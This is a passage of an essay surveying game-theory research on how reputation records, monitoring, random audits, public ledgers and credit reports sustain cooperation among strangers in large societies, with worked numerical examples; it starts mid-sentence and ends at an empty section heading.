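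People may nevertheless find money easier to use. In *Money and Trust among Strangers* (2013), Camera, Casari and Bigoni gave participants repeated chances to help anonymous partners. Without tokens, cooperation fell as groups got larger, although full cooperation was an equilibrium at every size. With worthless electronic tokens, participants began to demand a token for help, and cooperation held up in the larger groups. In *Money Is More than Memory* (2020), Bigoni, Camera and Casari compared tokens directly with a public record of past behaviour. In theory the record should have worked at least as well, but participants cooperated more with tokens. One plausible explanation is that a helper who gets a token doesn't have to interpret a stranger's past or trust others to interpret hers correctly. This finding is uncomfortable for defenders of transparency because it suggests that people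 can have the information they need and still fail to use it.

### Traders who edit their own records

Strangers can complete a simple exchange with money alone, but a buyer who can't judge quality in advance also wants to know how the seller treated earlier customers. Sellers with good histories would presumably be glad to show them, but those with bad histories can show only the good parts. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) examines what happens when people choose which parts of their past to disclose.

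In the model, players from two very large populations meet in random pairs. Each player's action produces a signal, such as a review, and she then decides whether to keep it on her record or erase it. Her next partner sees everything she has kept, but not how many deals she has made or when. In every round, a fixed share of players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Pei proved that if players live long enough, they almost always defect in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

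A player who can erase her record can delete the evidence of what she did today and start tomorrow with the record she had this morning. Nobody can threaten her with a worse future, so others can motivate her to cooperate only by promising a better one, and there is a limit to how high her payoff can rise.

With g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, cooperating lowers a player's payoff today by at least 0.5, so it must raise her average future payoff by at least 0.056 per round to be worthwhile. Since that average lies between 0 and 1.5, cooperating can be worthwhile for her at most 27 times in her life. If she makes 1,000 deals, she cooperates in fewer than 3% of them.

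For more patient players, this count is larger, and Pei's proof uses an additional argument. If players with poor records cooperate often, they soon reach the best possible standing, where they have nothing further to gain and stop cooperating. When lives are long, most of the population has reached that point. If players with poor records rarely cooperate, there is little cooperation to begin with.

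Cooperation can survive at intermediate lifespans, but it is one-sided in the equilibrium that Pei constructs. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against everyone. Newcomers accept this because cooperating once makes them established too. This equilibrium requires that a player gain more by defecting against a cooperator (g) than by defecting against a defector (ℓ). When g ≤ ℓ, Pei found no cooperation at any lifespan in equilibria that survive small private differences in players' payoffs.

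This is the clearest formal argument for compulsion, because it identifies what voluntary disclosure lacks. A longer future makes cooperation easier when records are complete, since a cheat has more to lose, but when people can edit their records, cooperation breaks down if the future is long enough. A rule against erasing bad reports would remove a step the proof needs. Pei's motivating examples include restaurants that bribe customers to withdraw bad Yelp reviews. He also cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found many more dissatisfied buyers.

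The argument rests on several assumptions, and each suggests a remedy short of making every transaction public. One is that erasing is cheap. Pei's result still holds if erasing requires a small bribe to the reviewer, but it may not hold if the bribe is large. Another is that players can hide signals but can't invent them, so fake good reviews would be a further problem that a ban on deletion wouldn't solve.

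Partners also can't see how many deals a player has made. In older models of disclosure by Grossman and Milgrom, everyone knows what evidence a person could have shown, so others infer that withheld evidence is bad. By contrast, a short record here might belong to an honest newcomer or to a long-time cheat. If a platform or a tax office published only the number of deals each seller had made, customers could compare it with the number of reviews and treat any missing reviews as bad.

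Above all, the players in Pei's model control their own records. With gossip or the law merchant's list of unpaid judgments, the victim decides what to report and the cheat can't block it. So the theorem is a strong argument against letting people delete the evidence of their own cheating, but it gives much less support to a rule that would also expose deals nobody complained about.

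## How much must be observed as a society grows

A victim can report a cheat only if she knows who he is. When a thousand factories share a river, nobody downstream can tell which of them dumped waste. Cooperation then depends on what people can learn from the state of the river or from checks on individual factories.

With perfect monitoring, cooperation doesn't necessarily require more patience as the number of people grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give an example in which even one bit of information per round is enough. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever anyone fails to contribute to a shared pool, and everyone then stops contributing. The alarm doesn't identify the culprit, but it can deter cheating in a group of any size because one person's failure sets it off.

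An alarm that sounds whenever anyone fails to contribute stops working in large groups once people make mistakes. Suppose everyone tries to contribute but each person accidentally fails 10% of the time. In a group of ten, a member's contribution affects whether the alarm sounds only if the other nine all succeed, which has a probability of 39%. In a group of 100, the probability is about one in 34,000. The alarm sounds in almost every round whatever she does, so it gives her almost no reason to contribute.

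### One total for everybody

A more forgiving alarm would allow for the usual number of accidents. Suppose each taxpayer owes one unit, and a government announces only whether total receipts reached a target. With a million taxpayers and the same 10% accident rate, the number of missing payments has a standard deviation of 300. One person's payment changes the announcement only if everyone else's payments fall exactly one unit short of the target. Even if the government sets the target where this is most likely, a taxpayer who withholds has only about a 1.2/√N chance of changing the announcement, where N is the number of taxpayers.

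| Taxpayers | Chance that one person tips the result | Upper limit on the deterrent at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 0.12 |

In the last column, she loses all future cooperation, worth δ/(1−δ) = 99, if the target is missed. For a million taxpayers, even this extreme threat is much too weak to offset a temptation gain of 0.5.

A better rule for turning payments into a yes-or-no result wouldn't help much. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky proved in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* that simple majority rule already gives people the greatest possible average influence over a collective outcome. Wolitzky notes that the problem arises wherever a large population produces one aggregate signal, such as a market price, a team's output or the level of pollution in shared water.

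Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reached a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a computer-science standard for protecting people in databases. Published data meet this standard if changing one person's entry barely changes the probability of any result. If it changes each probability by at most about 1%, and a future of full cooperation is worth 9 (at δ = 0.9), then cheating puts at most about 0.09 at risk. Pai and colleagues proved that if the signals are private enough, players in every equilibrium act almost as they would in a one-off game, so publishing statistics that hide individuals well can't deter cheating.

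### Information per person

Publishing the exact revenue would reveal more than a yes or no, but still very little about each taxpayer. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much a signal reveals using channel capacity, a concept from information theory. In their model, each person's choice leads to an individual outcome, with some random error that is independent of everyone else's. The group then sees a signal that depends on these outcomes. Channel capacity, C, is the maximum average amount by which the signal can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes. Dividing it by the number of people, N, gives per-capita channel capacity, C/N, which is roughly how much information the group gathers about each person per round.

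A revenue figure that can take 1,024 values carries at most ten bits of information, or 0.00001 bits per taxpayer if there are a million taxpayers. A register showing whether each taxpayer had paid could carry up to one bit per taxpayer, or 100,000 times as much.

The main theorem is that cooperation is impossible if the information per person, C/N, is much smaller than the discount rate, 1−δ. In every equilibrium, people then behave on average almost as if there were no future. At δ = 0.99 the discount rate is 0.01, a thousand times the information per person in the revenue figure.

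The proof assumes that people's errors are independent. The information the signal carries about each person then adds up to at most C, so the average per person is at most C/N. A person's choice can affect the signal only to the extent that the signal carries information about her outcome. If it carries almost none, other people's future behaviour can hardly depend on what she did, so she loses little by cheating.

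More exactly, the average gain from cheating that people can be deterred from taking is at most a constant times

√( δ/(1−δ) × C/N ).

The constant is large and depends on the error rate and the range of payoffs. Suppose errors occur 10% of the time, δ is 0.99, the signal carries ten bits, and the temptation to cheat is a fifth of the range of payoffs. The theorem then rules out full cooperation among ten million people but not among one million. The theorem is a better guide to how the need for information grows than to the exact amount a particular society needs.

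This limit applies whether everyone sees the signal, different people see different parts of it, or a neutral mediator sees all of it and privately advises each person what to do. So a government can't solve the problem by publicising the total more widely. Somebody has to collect more information about individuals, though in principle that information could stay confidential.

When people trade in pairs, by contrast, each trader sees what her partner did, so the information per person doesn't shrink as the population grows. The obstacle is that this information is scattered among people who may never meet. Online rating systems also collect separate information about each seller, so Sugaya and Wolitzky count them among the cases where their condition is fairly easy to meet.

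Independent errors are a reasonable assumption for forgotten payments, but a less reasonable one for failures with a common cause. If storms stopped either every delivery or none, a single missing delivery on a calm day would stand out in a group of any size. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether some version of their result holds under a weaker assumption.

They also proved a near-converse. Patient players can sustain almost any outcome that they all clearly prefer to the equilibria of the one-off game, provided that (1−δ) × N × log N / C is close to zero. This requires more information than the impossibility theorem does, by a factor of log N, which is about 14 for a million people. The sufficient conditions also require:

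- a separate signal about each person;
- signals that change noticeably when she cheats, and not only through extremely rare events;
- a limit on what anyone can gain by cheating, however large the group.

Some price wars violate the limit on gains. If the market grows with the number of firms and one firm can win all of it by undercutting the rest, the gain from undercutting grows too.

The factor of log N comes from the reward scheme used in the proof. The scheme keeps a running score for each person over a long block of rounds and adjusts their later payoffs accordingly. If anyone's score drifts too far through bad luck, the scheme can no longer motivate them, and everybody's behaviour has to change until the block ends. The more people there are, the longer the blocks must be to keep it unlikely that anyone has such bad luck.

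### Punishing everyone or only the cheat

A society that knows only totals can still use collective punishment, which does not require knowing who cheated. David Hume thought it worked for two neighbours draining a shared meadow, since each knows that the project ends if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could not manage it. Sugaya and Wolitzky see their result on collective punishment as a formal version of this intuition.

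Suppose a group stops cooperating for ever if too many contributions are missing in a round. Let F be the chance that this happens when everyone is honest, and D the amount by which one person raises that chance by withholding. Cooperation might end by accident in any round, so it is worth only 1/(1−δ+δF) to each member. The threat therefore deters her if

δD / (1−δ+δF) ≥ g.

A strict limit on missing contributions gives each person more influence, but honest groups often exceed it by accident. A lenient limit avoids most accidents, but one person's contribution almost never matters. The table shows the lowest δ at which any limit works, if honest people fail 10% of the time and g is 0.5. The last column shows the lowest δ if the group can see who failed, expels only those people and replaces them with newcomers.

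| Members | Best limit: failures that end cooperation | Minimum δ, everyone punished | Minimum δ, only those who failed expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.985 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.999999986 | 0.37 |

When accidents can happen, collective punishment works in a group of a thousand only if members value the whole future at about 71 million times the payoff from one round. Without accidents, a discount factor δ of one third would be enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that, in general, 1/(1−δ) must grow almost exponentially with group size N for collective punishment to provide any real incentive.

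This holds even if the group sees every individual outcome perfectly. When everyone is punished together, the group decides only whether to punish, and a single yes-or-no signal is enough for that. A society could publish everyone's conduct and still fail to deter cheating if its only response were to abandon the common project.

Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales, and producers who break the rules can have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and may eventually lose their farms. Members don't seem to comply out of fear of a general price war. The example fits the theory but is only an illustration, and they call for experiments on whether targeted penalties work better in large groups even when information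 is scarce.

### Checking a few people at random

Information about individuals doesn't have to cover everyone in every round. Suppose an authority checks K of N people at random each round and learns exactly what each of them did. It bans anyone it catches cheating from all future cooperation, which would have been worth δ/(1−δ). The deterrent is therefore

(K/N) × δ/(1−δ).

This has the same form as the expected fine in a one-off exchange, with lost future income in place of the fine. With a million people, 1,000 checks per round and a δ of 0.99, the deterrent is 0.001 × 99, or about 0.1. That is too little for a temptation gain of 0.5. The authority needs

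K ≥ gN(1−δ)/δ,

which is 5,051 people, or about 0.5% of the population. If K equals N, the condition becomes δ ≥ g/(1+g), the usual one for perfect monitoring.

| δ | Checks needed per round in a population of a million (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 55,556 |
| 0.99 | 5,051 |
| 0.999 | 501 |

The share of the population that must be checked depends on how patient people are and how much cheating tempts them, but not on the population's size. A country ten times as large needs ten times as many checks, but it also has ten times as many people to pay for them. The same number of checks also deters someone who plans to cheat in every round until he is caught. Searching his older deals wouldn't reduce the number of checks needed, because his latest deal is enough to convict him.

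These checks collect at most 5,051 bits per round, or about 0.005 bits per person. That is half the discount rate of 0.01, so the requirement has the order of magnitude that the impossibility theorem suggests. It has no factor of log N because these checks never catch an honest person. If honest people failed by accident 10% of the time and were banned for it, the authority would need to check 5,942 people per round.

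The calculation depends heavily on the ban being lifelong. Suppose each of a million traders makes one deal a day, values a payoff next year 5% less than one today, and has a 5% chance each year of leaving the market. Then 141 checks a day are enough, or about 5% of traders a year. But a persistent cheat would go uncaught for an average of 19 years, and so remote a threat would probably deter few people. If a ban lasted only one year, the authority would need about 1,440 checks a day, or more than half a million a year.

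This result only partly supports mandatory transparency. A large society needs evidence about identifiable people, not just aggregate figures, but it may not need to make every transaction visible. A rule could require everyone to keep records and show them to an inspector if selected, while most deals stayed private. Nobody could be exempt or know in advance that they wouldn't be selected, and the records would have to exist before the selection so that cheats couldn't invent them afterwards.

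### How much evidence to gather before punishing

Expelling people after a single failure is harsh when honest people fail 10% of the time. An honest member whose every contribution is visible would last only ten rounds on average. If the group waited for two failures in a row, she would last 110 rounds, and with three in a row, 1,110. But under the three-failure rule, a calculating member could withhold two contributions out of every three and risk expulsion only if an accident spoiled the third.

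The amount of evidence that players need depends on how patient they are. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium a player's gain from cheating is at most

√( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how much the signals differ statistically when a player cheats. The payoff variance measures how much her payoffs vary during play, which limits how much others can reward or punish her.

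They apply this to a two-person prisoner's dilemma in which g and ℓ are both 1 and a separate signal about each player's action is correct with a fixed probability. Their formula gives these upper limits on the players' average payoff, compared with 1 for full cooperation:

| Accuracy of the signal | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 55% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
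| 51% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

When a signal's accuracy is close to 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, halving its distance from 50% cuts detectability to about a quarter. The discount rate must then also fall to about a quarter to keep the same limit.

Patient players can review many rounds together, which averages out some of the noise. But the longer the review, the less likely any single round is to decide the result, just as one taxpayer rarely decides whether receipts reach the target. For a player with a discount rate of 1−δ, a useful review can cover about 1/(1−δ) rounds, and the chance that one round decides the result is roughly √(1−δ). Dividing the discount rate by 100 therefore makes the future worth about 100 times as much but strengthens incentives only about tenfold.

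Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved that cooperation is possible when detectability is much larger than the discount rate, if each player has a separate public signal and no signal is extremely rare. The ratio of detectability to the discount rate that their proof requires can be far higher than the ratio known to be necessary. In a version of their example with very frequent rounds, an average payoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of at least 2, but their proof that players can achieve it applies only when the ratio is about 340 or more.

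Neither theorem gives a group a simple rule for when to punish. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, designed two such rules for games in which players agree to act at random with fixed probabilities. For example, an inspector might promise to open one file in ten at random, and nobody can tell from a single file whether he is keeping the promise.

In one scheme, the players keep a score for each person. After each action, they multiply the person's score by how often that person has chosen that action so far, divided by the probability with which they promised to choose it. The score tends to grow if the person isn't following the agreement. Everyone stops cooperating for good if any score reaches N/γ, where N is the number of players and γ is the highest acceptable chance of ever punishing an honest group. With γ at 5%, the threshold is 40 for two players and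 20,000 for a thousand. Because the scores grow by multiplication, the larger group needs only about 2.7 times as much evidence about each person, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Waiting for this evidence gives a cheat time to profit. If detection takes 20 rounds on average, g is 0.5 and γ is 5%, the condition in Capitaine and colleagues requires a δ of about 0.95, compared with 0.33 when players spot every deviation immediately. The scheme also protects only against people who cheat at a steady rate. Someone with a long honest record could start cheating, and his old behaviour would keep his score low for a while.

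Their other scheme removes this protection by evaluating each block of rounds separately, without regard to earlier ones. It deters any pattern of cheating, but every block carries a small risk of a false alarm, so even an honest group will eventually be punished if the game goes on long enough. The blocks can also be extremely long. With two possible actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.1 million rounds per block for two players and 1.8 million for a thousand. These lengths are sufficient for the proof but may be far longer than necessary, so they offer little practical guidance.

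Capitaine and colleagues compare their approach to financial auditing and to the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's blood and other markers over time and leads to sanctions when natural variation becomes an unlikely explanation. In their model, however, one false alarm ends cooperation for everybody, so the standard of evidence rises with the number of players. When an anti-doping agency punishes one athlete, the sport continues. Individual penalties limit the damage from each mistake, but the number of mistakes still grows with the population. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest people a year would flag about 1,000 of them in a population of a million.

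## What a public record has to contain

A register that lists only each trader's own actions can fail to support cooperation, even if it identifies every trader, contains no errors and covers every deal. Suppose Anna's entry for last Tuesday reads "defected". She may have cheated an honest partner, or she may have protected herself against a notorious cheat, and a new partner can't tell which from the register.

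*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) calls a record first-order if it depends only on a player's own actions, and second-order if it also depends on what her partners did to her. It classes eBay's ratings as first-order, because users learn nothing about how a seller's earlier customers behaved. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a partner left about his own past partners, which is a form of second-order information.

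### The trouble with listing only actions

Let v be the amount by which a player's future payoff is higher if her record shows that she cooperated today than if it shows that she defected. A first-order record doesn't show what her partner did, so v is the same whether he is honest or a cheat. If traders are to cooperate with honest partners and punish cheats, v has to meet two conditions:

- v ≥ g, so that she cooperates with a cooperator although defecting would gain her g today.
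- v ≤ ℓ, so that she defects against a defector although cooperating would improve her record.

If g is larger than ℓ, no value of v meets both conditions. An example is g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the payoffs in Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 article on the evolution of cooperation.

| Value of a cooperative entry (v) | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Defect | Defect |
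| 0.75 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 1.2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The last row fails because v comes from how other people treat a player with a better record. If everybody cooperates with everybody, a bad record doesn't change how a player is treated, so v is zero. The middle row fails because when two people with identical records meet, each would want to do the opposite of the other, but a rule based on records gives them both the same action. The remaining case is that people treat all partners alike. Then no one's record affects how others treat her, so she does best to defect.

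Clark and colleagues prove that if g is at least as large as ℓ, constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player strictly prefers her own action to the alternative. This holds however patient the players are and however long the records are. The result covers the swap of caps, in which g and ℓ are equal.

Satoru Takahashi had reached the same conclusion in 2010, but as Wolitzky notes, he also found cooperative equilibria that are not strict. In these, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and treat good and bad records differently only by custom. *Observations on Cooperation* shows how fragile such equilibria are. If a few people each behave in a fixed way, a partner who has often defected is more likely to defect again. When g is above ℓ, a trader gains most by defecting against partners whose records suggest they will cooperate, so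 she saves any cooperation for those whose records suggest they will defect. People who always defect then get better treatment than people who cooperate, and cooperation collapses.

### Adding what the partner did

A second-order record can distinguish between the two meanings of Anna's entry. Suppose that a trader loses her good standing only by defecting on a partner who cooperated, as with the blacklists that traders share through gossip. Two traders cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect.

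With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, a trader in good standing is honest with others in good standing if δ is at least 0.5, the usual threshold of g/(1+g). She expects a trader in bad standing to defect. Defecting too gives her 0 instead of −0.5, and she keeps her good standing because both defections are on the record.

The record doesn't have to include the partner's standing, because the partner's own defection reveals it. Clark and colleagues prove that such records can support almost complete cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, provided that players live long enough and errors are rare. Under the rule used in their proof, players keep their good standing only if both sides did the same thing, so the victim of a cheat loses hers too. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't seem to require penalizing the victim, because cooperating with a known cheat already lowers a player's payoff by ℓ, and players need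 no further penalty to avoid it.

The scheme can fail when one trader acts before the other. Suppose a trader in bad standing delivers his goods before his partner has to pay. She pays, because otherwise her record would show that she defected on someone who cooperated. His bad record therefore doesn't hurt him, and the threat of a bad record no longer deters cheating. The remedy is for each trader's record to also show the partner's standing at the time of the deal.

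Small samples cause another problem. Players in *Observations on Cooperation* see only a few encounters from a partner's past, and the population again includes a few people with fixed habits. Whether full cooperation is possible depends on what the sample shows:

| What a new partner sees, in at least two past deals | g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 | g = 0.7, ℓ = 0.5 | g = 2.5, ℓ = 3 | g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
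| The player's own actions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What both sides did | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The player's actions towards cooperators only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row contains more information than the fourth but supports cooperation in fewer games. At g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, a cheat gains 1 from each defection and loses 1.5 from each retaliation, so deterring him takes an average of two retaliations for every three defections. Retaliation is then so common that most people seen defecting on a cooperator are ordinary traders who were retaliating, while a mutual defection more often involves a habitual cheat. Observers therefore have more reason to distrust someone after a mutual defection than after a defection on a cooperator, but deterrence requires the reverse. If the record leaves out what a player did to defectors,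 nobody can hold a justified defection against her.

### When a list of actions is enough

If g is smaller than ℓ, a first-order record can work because v can lie between them. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, a cooperative entry worth 0.75 gives a trader enough reason to be honest with honest partners but not to cooperate with cheats. But her own record gets worse each time she punishes a cheat.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, calculated how much this limits cooperation under a simple rule. A record counts a player's defections and is good as long as the count stays below some limit. Two players cooperate if both have good records and otherwise defect. In a society where a share x of people have good records, an honest trader may be one defection short of the limit. If nobody makes mistakes and lives are long, she can expect x/(1−x)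 more honest deals before she meets someone with a bad record, defects on him and loses her own good record. If those deals are worth more to her than ℓ, her loss from cooperating with a defector, she will cooperate with him to protect her record, and the punishment fails. So x/(1−x) can't exceed ℓ, and at most ℓ/(1+ℓ) of the population can have good records.

With ℓ = 2.5, the ceiling is 71%. The rule also requires g to be below ℓ/(1+ℓ), so when g = 0.5, ℓ must be above 1. Under this simple rule, a substantial minority is shut out of cooperation even though nobody set out to cheat.

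More complicated rules do better. Clark and colleagues (2021) show that first-order records can support nearly full cooperation when g is below both ℓ and 1, or when ℓ is larger than g+g². Between those regions, robust cooperation is impossible even though g is below ℓ. At g = 1.5, for example, ℓ has to exceed 3.75. When g is 1 or more, some traders must also cooperate with everyone, including known cheats. In the equilibrium they construct, these traders are one mark away from permanent exclusion and would rather let a cheat exploit them than risk another mark. Because they hold back, honest people drop out more slowly. It is hard to see how a real population would settle on such a custom.

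Letting traders refuse a deal is a much simpler solution. Suppose either side can walk away, and both then get 0.2. People cooperate with anyone who has never defected and refuse to deal with anyone else. Nobody is tempted to refuse an honest partner, because that would cut her payoff from 1 to 0.2. The record therefore only needs to include defections, and it no longer matters that it doesn't distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. With g = 1, a cheat gains 1 once and loses 0.8 in every later round, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.56. If walking away gave 0.6, the threshold would rise to 0.71, because exclusion is a milder punishment for people with good alternatives.

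The objection to first-order records therefore applies in considerably fewer cases. A customer who reads bad reviews can usually shop elsewhere, and no one mistakes her decision for fraud. Clark and colleagues connect the result to a debate about human evolution, in which Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala argue that people sustain cooperation mostly by avoiding cheats, not by actively punishing them. But avoidance isn't always possible, as when factories share a river with a polluter.

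First-order records are also enough when only one side can profit by cheating. A buyer who pays in advance and wants only to deal with honest sellers has no defections of her own to justify, so she can rely on a list of the seller's actions. One-way ratings of sellers fit this case fairly well.

### Image scoring and standing

Evolutionary biologists met the same difficulty when studying indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. They usually model it with the donation game, in which a donor can give somebody else a benefit b at a smaller cost c. If two people can each help the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which g and ℓ both equal c/(b−c), which is the point at which first-order records stop working.

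In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which helping improves a person's image, refusing to help damages it, and people help only those with a good image. The weakness is that a donor who refuses to help someone with a bad image damages her own image.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) gives conditions for stable cooperation that closely resemble the ones for g and ℓ. Helping must improve the donor's reputation by an amount worth more than c when the recipient is good, and less than c when the recipient is bad. Image scoring can't meet both conditions, because helping turns a bad reputation into a good one whoever receives the help, so the improvement is worth b in both cases.

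A norm can escape this by judging an act according to who was on the receiving end. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, compare image scoring with three such norms. All four approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing one. They differ over bad recipients:

| Norm | Donor who helps a bad person | Donor who refuses a bad person | Reputational value of helping a bad person | Share with good reputations if errors are rare |
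|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | b | 50% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | −b | Nearly 100% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0 | 50% |

The last column assumes that donors help good people and refuse bad ones, and that observers misjudge acts equally often in either direction. Shunning gives donors the right incentives, but a donor who meets a bad person gets a bad reputation whatever she does. Half the population ends up with a bad reputation, even if mistakes are very rare.

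Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all the norms that also take the donor's own reputation into account and found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, a good donor helps good people and refuses bad ones without losing her good reputation.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, looked for similar norms in public goods games with three players. Under all of the 128 most successful norms, a good player should contribute if both of the others are good and withhold if exactly one is bad. With error rates of 2%, these norms kept payoffs above 90% of the maximum. Groups of four followed the same pattern. In a group of 100 where 2% of people have bad reputations, however, a player following the same rule could contribute only about 14% of the time, because at least one other member would usually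 be bad. Under 12 of the 128 norms, if too many people already had bad reputations, the remaining good reputations disappeared as well.

Judging acts in context requires more information. Clark and colleagues (2019) object that to know whether a refusal was justified, an observer needs the recipient's reputation, which depends on the reputations of the people he dealt with, and so on without end. A second-order record ends this regress in trade, because both sides act and a bad partner can be identified by his defection. In a donation game the recipient does nothing, so there is no act to learn from.

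Missing information can hinder cooperation more when people can't look up reputations than when some acts go unobserved. Kim and Murase first suppose that observers see only one act in ten and otherwise leave a donor's reputation unchanged. Each act is then a tenth as likely to affect her reputation, but the reputation lasts ten times as long, so the conditions for cooperation stay the same. They then suppose that observers judge every act, but donors can see a recipient's reputation only a fraction s of the time. If donors give unknown people the benefit of the doubt, b must exceed c/s, which is ten times the cost when s is 10%. So a register that covers a tenth of all deals but that everyone can consult may support more cooperation than a complete one that people can rarely consult. The first result requires very patient people, though, because the model doesn't discount the future.

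### When people judge the same act differently

Kim and Murase assume that everyone agrees on who is good. If people form their own opinions, one mistake can start a chain of disagreements. Suppose two observers who follow stern judging disagree about Carl, and both watch Anna refuse to help him. The one who thinks Carl is bad approves of Anna, and the other disapproves. If she had helped him, their judgments would have been reversed. They now disagree about Anna too, which will affect how they judge the next person who deals with her. New mistakes add more disagreements. If the two always watch the same acts and make independent mistakes, they eventually disagree about half of all people, as they would if they judged by tossing coins.

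Simple standing is less vulnerable because everyone approves of a donor who helps, whatever they think of the recipient. Jiang and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that private judgments can make cooperation break down, that suitable tolerance can partly restore it, and that institutional records and gossip help people agree.

This is a good argument for publicity, but it supports publishing verdicts more than publishing raw evidence. People can disagree about what a recording of a disputed deal shows, but a list of unpaid judgments, like the one the law merchant kept, gives them a single answer. Even a wrong verdict can keep people's reactions consistent, although it weakens deterrence, as false accusations do.

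### What a payment ledger leaves out

Public ledgers are the closest thing to a working system of visible transactions. The best known is the Bitcoin blockchain, a list of every transfer of the digital currency, which anyone can read and which thousands of computers store and check. Nair and Sutter argue in *The Blockchain and Increasing Cooperative Efficacy* that such ledgers create trust between strangers by removing the need for a trusted record-keeper, such as a bank or auditor, who could alter the books or collude with one side. No single party can change a blockchain's history, anyone can help check it, and the software is open to inspection. They acknowledge that a coalition controlling more than half of the network could abuse its position, but expect any such attack to be brief.

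They suggest several uses. Shareholders could see what managers spend. Countries with corrupt land offices could keep property titles on a ledger, as Honduras was testing. People could also pledge money to a public good on condition that enough others did the same, and the ledger would release the payments automatically once the total reached the target. Conditional pledges suit a ledger particularly well because all anyone has to do is pay. They also remove the sucker's loss, since nobody pays if the others hold back, although a person may still hope the target will be reached without her.

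Most trades involve both payment and delivery, but a ledger of payments records only the payment. Suppose one seller ships all of the 100 orders that customers have paid for, and another ships 60. If neither gives refunds, the ledger looks the same for both. For sellers, it is therefore less informative than a first-order record, which would include whether they delivered. The ledger is ambiguous for buyers too, because a buyer who pays nothing after placing an order may be cheating or may never have received the goods. The same gap weakens the case for visible company accounts, where a payment to a supplier doesn't show whether the firm got anything of value in return.

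Nair and Sutter's own example of a deal involving delivery relies on an arbitrator as well as a ledger. The service Bitrated let a buyer put her payment into a joint account recorded on the blockchain. If the two sides disagreed, an arbitrator they had both chosen decided who should get the money, and he and one of the traders had to sign to release it. The ledger stopped the arbitrator from taking the money himself. But he still had to find out whether the goods had arrived, and traders chose him by his rating, so the arrangement depended on another set of reputations.

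Devices can record some kinds of delivery. Nair and Sutter describe a company, Slock.it, that was developing locks for flats, cars and bicycles that would record each rental on the blockchain. Such a lock can show that the door opened for the tenant at the agreed time, but not that the flat was clean. Any tamper-proof ledger preserves false or incomplete entries just as it preserves true ones, so somebody still has to observe performance and describe it honestly.

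### How long to remember

If one bad entry excludes a trader for life, accidents gradually remove honest people from the market. Clark and colleagues analyse one scheme that restores a trader's good standing after a fixed number of deals in which both sides defect. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, two such deals are enough to deter cheating, since they reduce a cheat's payoff by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 in present value. If honest traders made a mistake in 1% of their deals, about 98% of them would be in good standing at any time.

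Deleting old entries from a record creates its own problem, which Wolitzky illustrates with work by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas on credit. A lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay it. Suppose lenders can see what a borrower did in each of the last five periods, and one borrower's only default was five periods ago. That default will drop off his record after this period whatever he does, so he has as much to lose from a new default as a borrower with a clean record. Lenders can therefore expect him to repay and have no reason to refuse him, which means a default brings only four periods of exclusion. The same reasoning then applies to a borrower who defaulted four periods ago, and so on until a default brings no exclusion at all. Bhaskar and Thomas showed that lending unravels in this way for records of any fixed length, in equilibria that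 survive small private differences in payoffs.

Lending can resume if lenders learn less. Suppose they see only whether a borrower defaulted at some point in the last five periods. A borrower who defaulted last period is a poor risk, because defaulting again would extend his exclusion by just one period. A borrower whose default is about to drop off the record is a good risk, but lenders can't tell the two apart and turn both away. Each lender would like to know more about her applicant, but if all lenders knew more, borrowers would lose their reason to repay.

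The result is a reason to prefer a coarse credit report to a detailed one of the same length. It doesn't show that a coarse report is better than a complete and permanent history, which avoids this unraveling because it never drops a default. Which of those two is better depends on how often honest borrowers default through bad luck.

### The price of a new name

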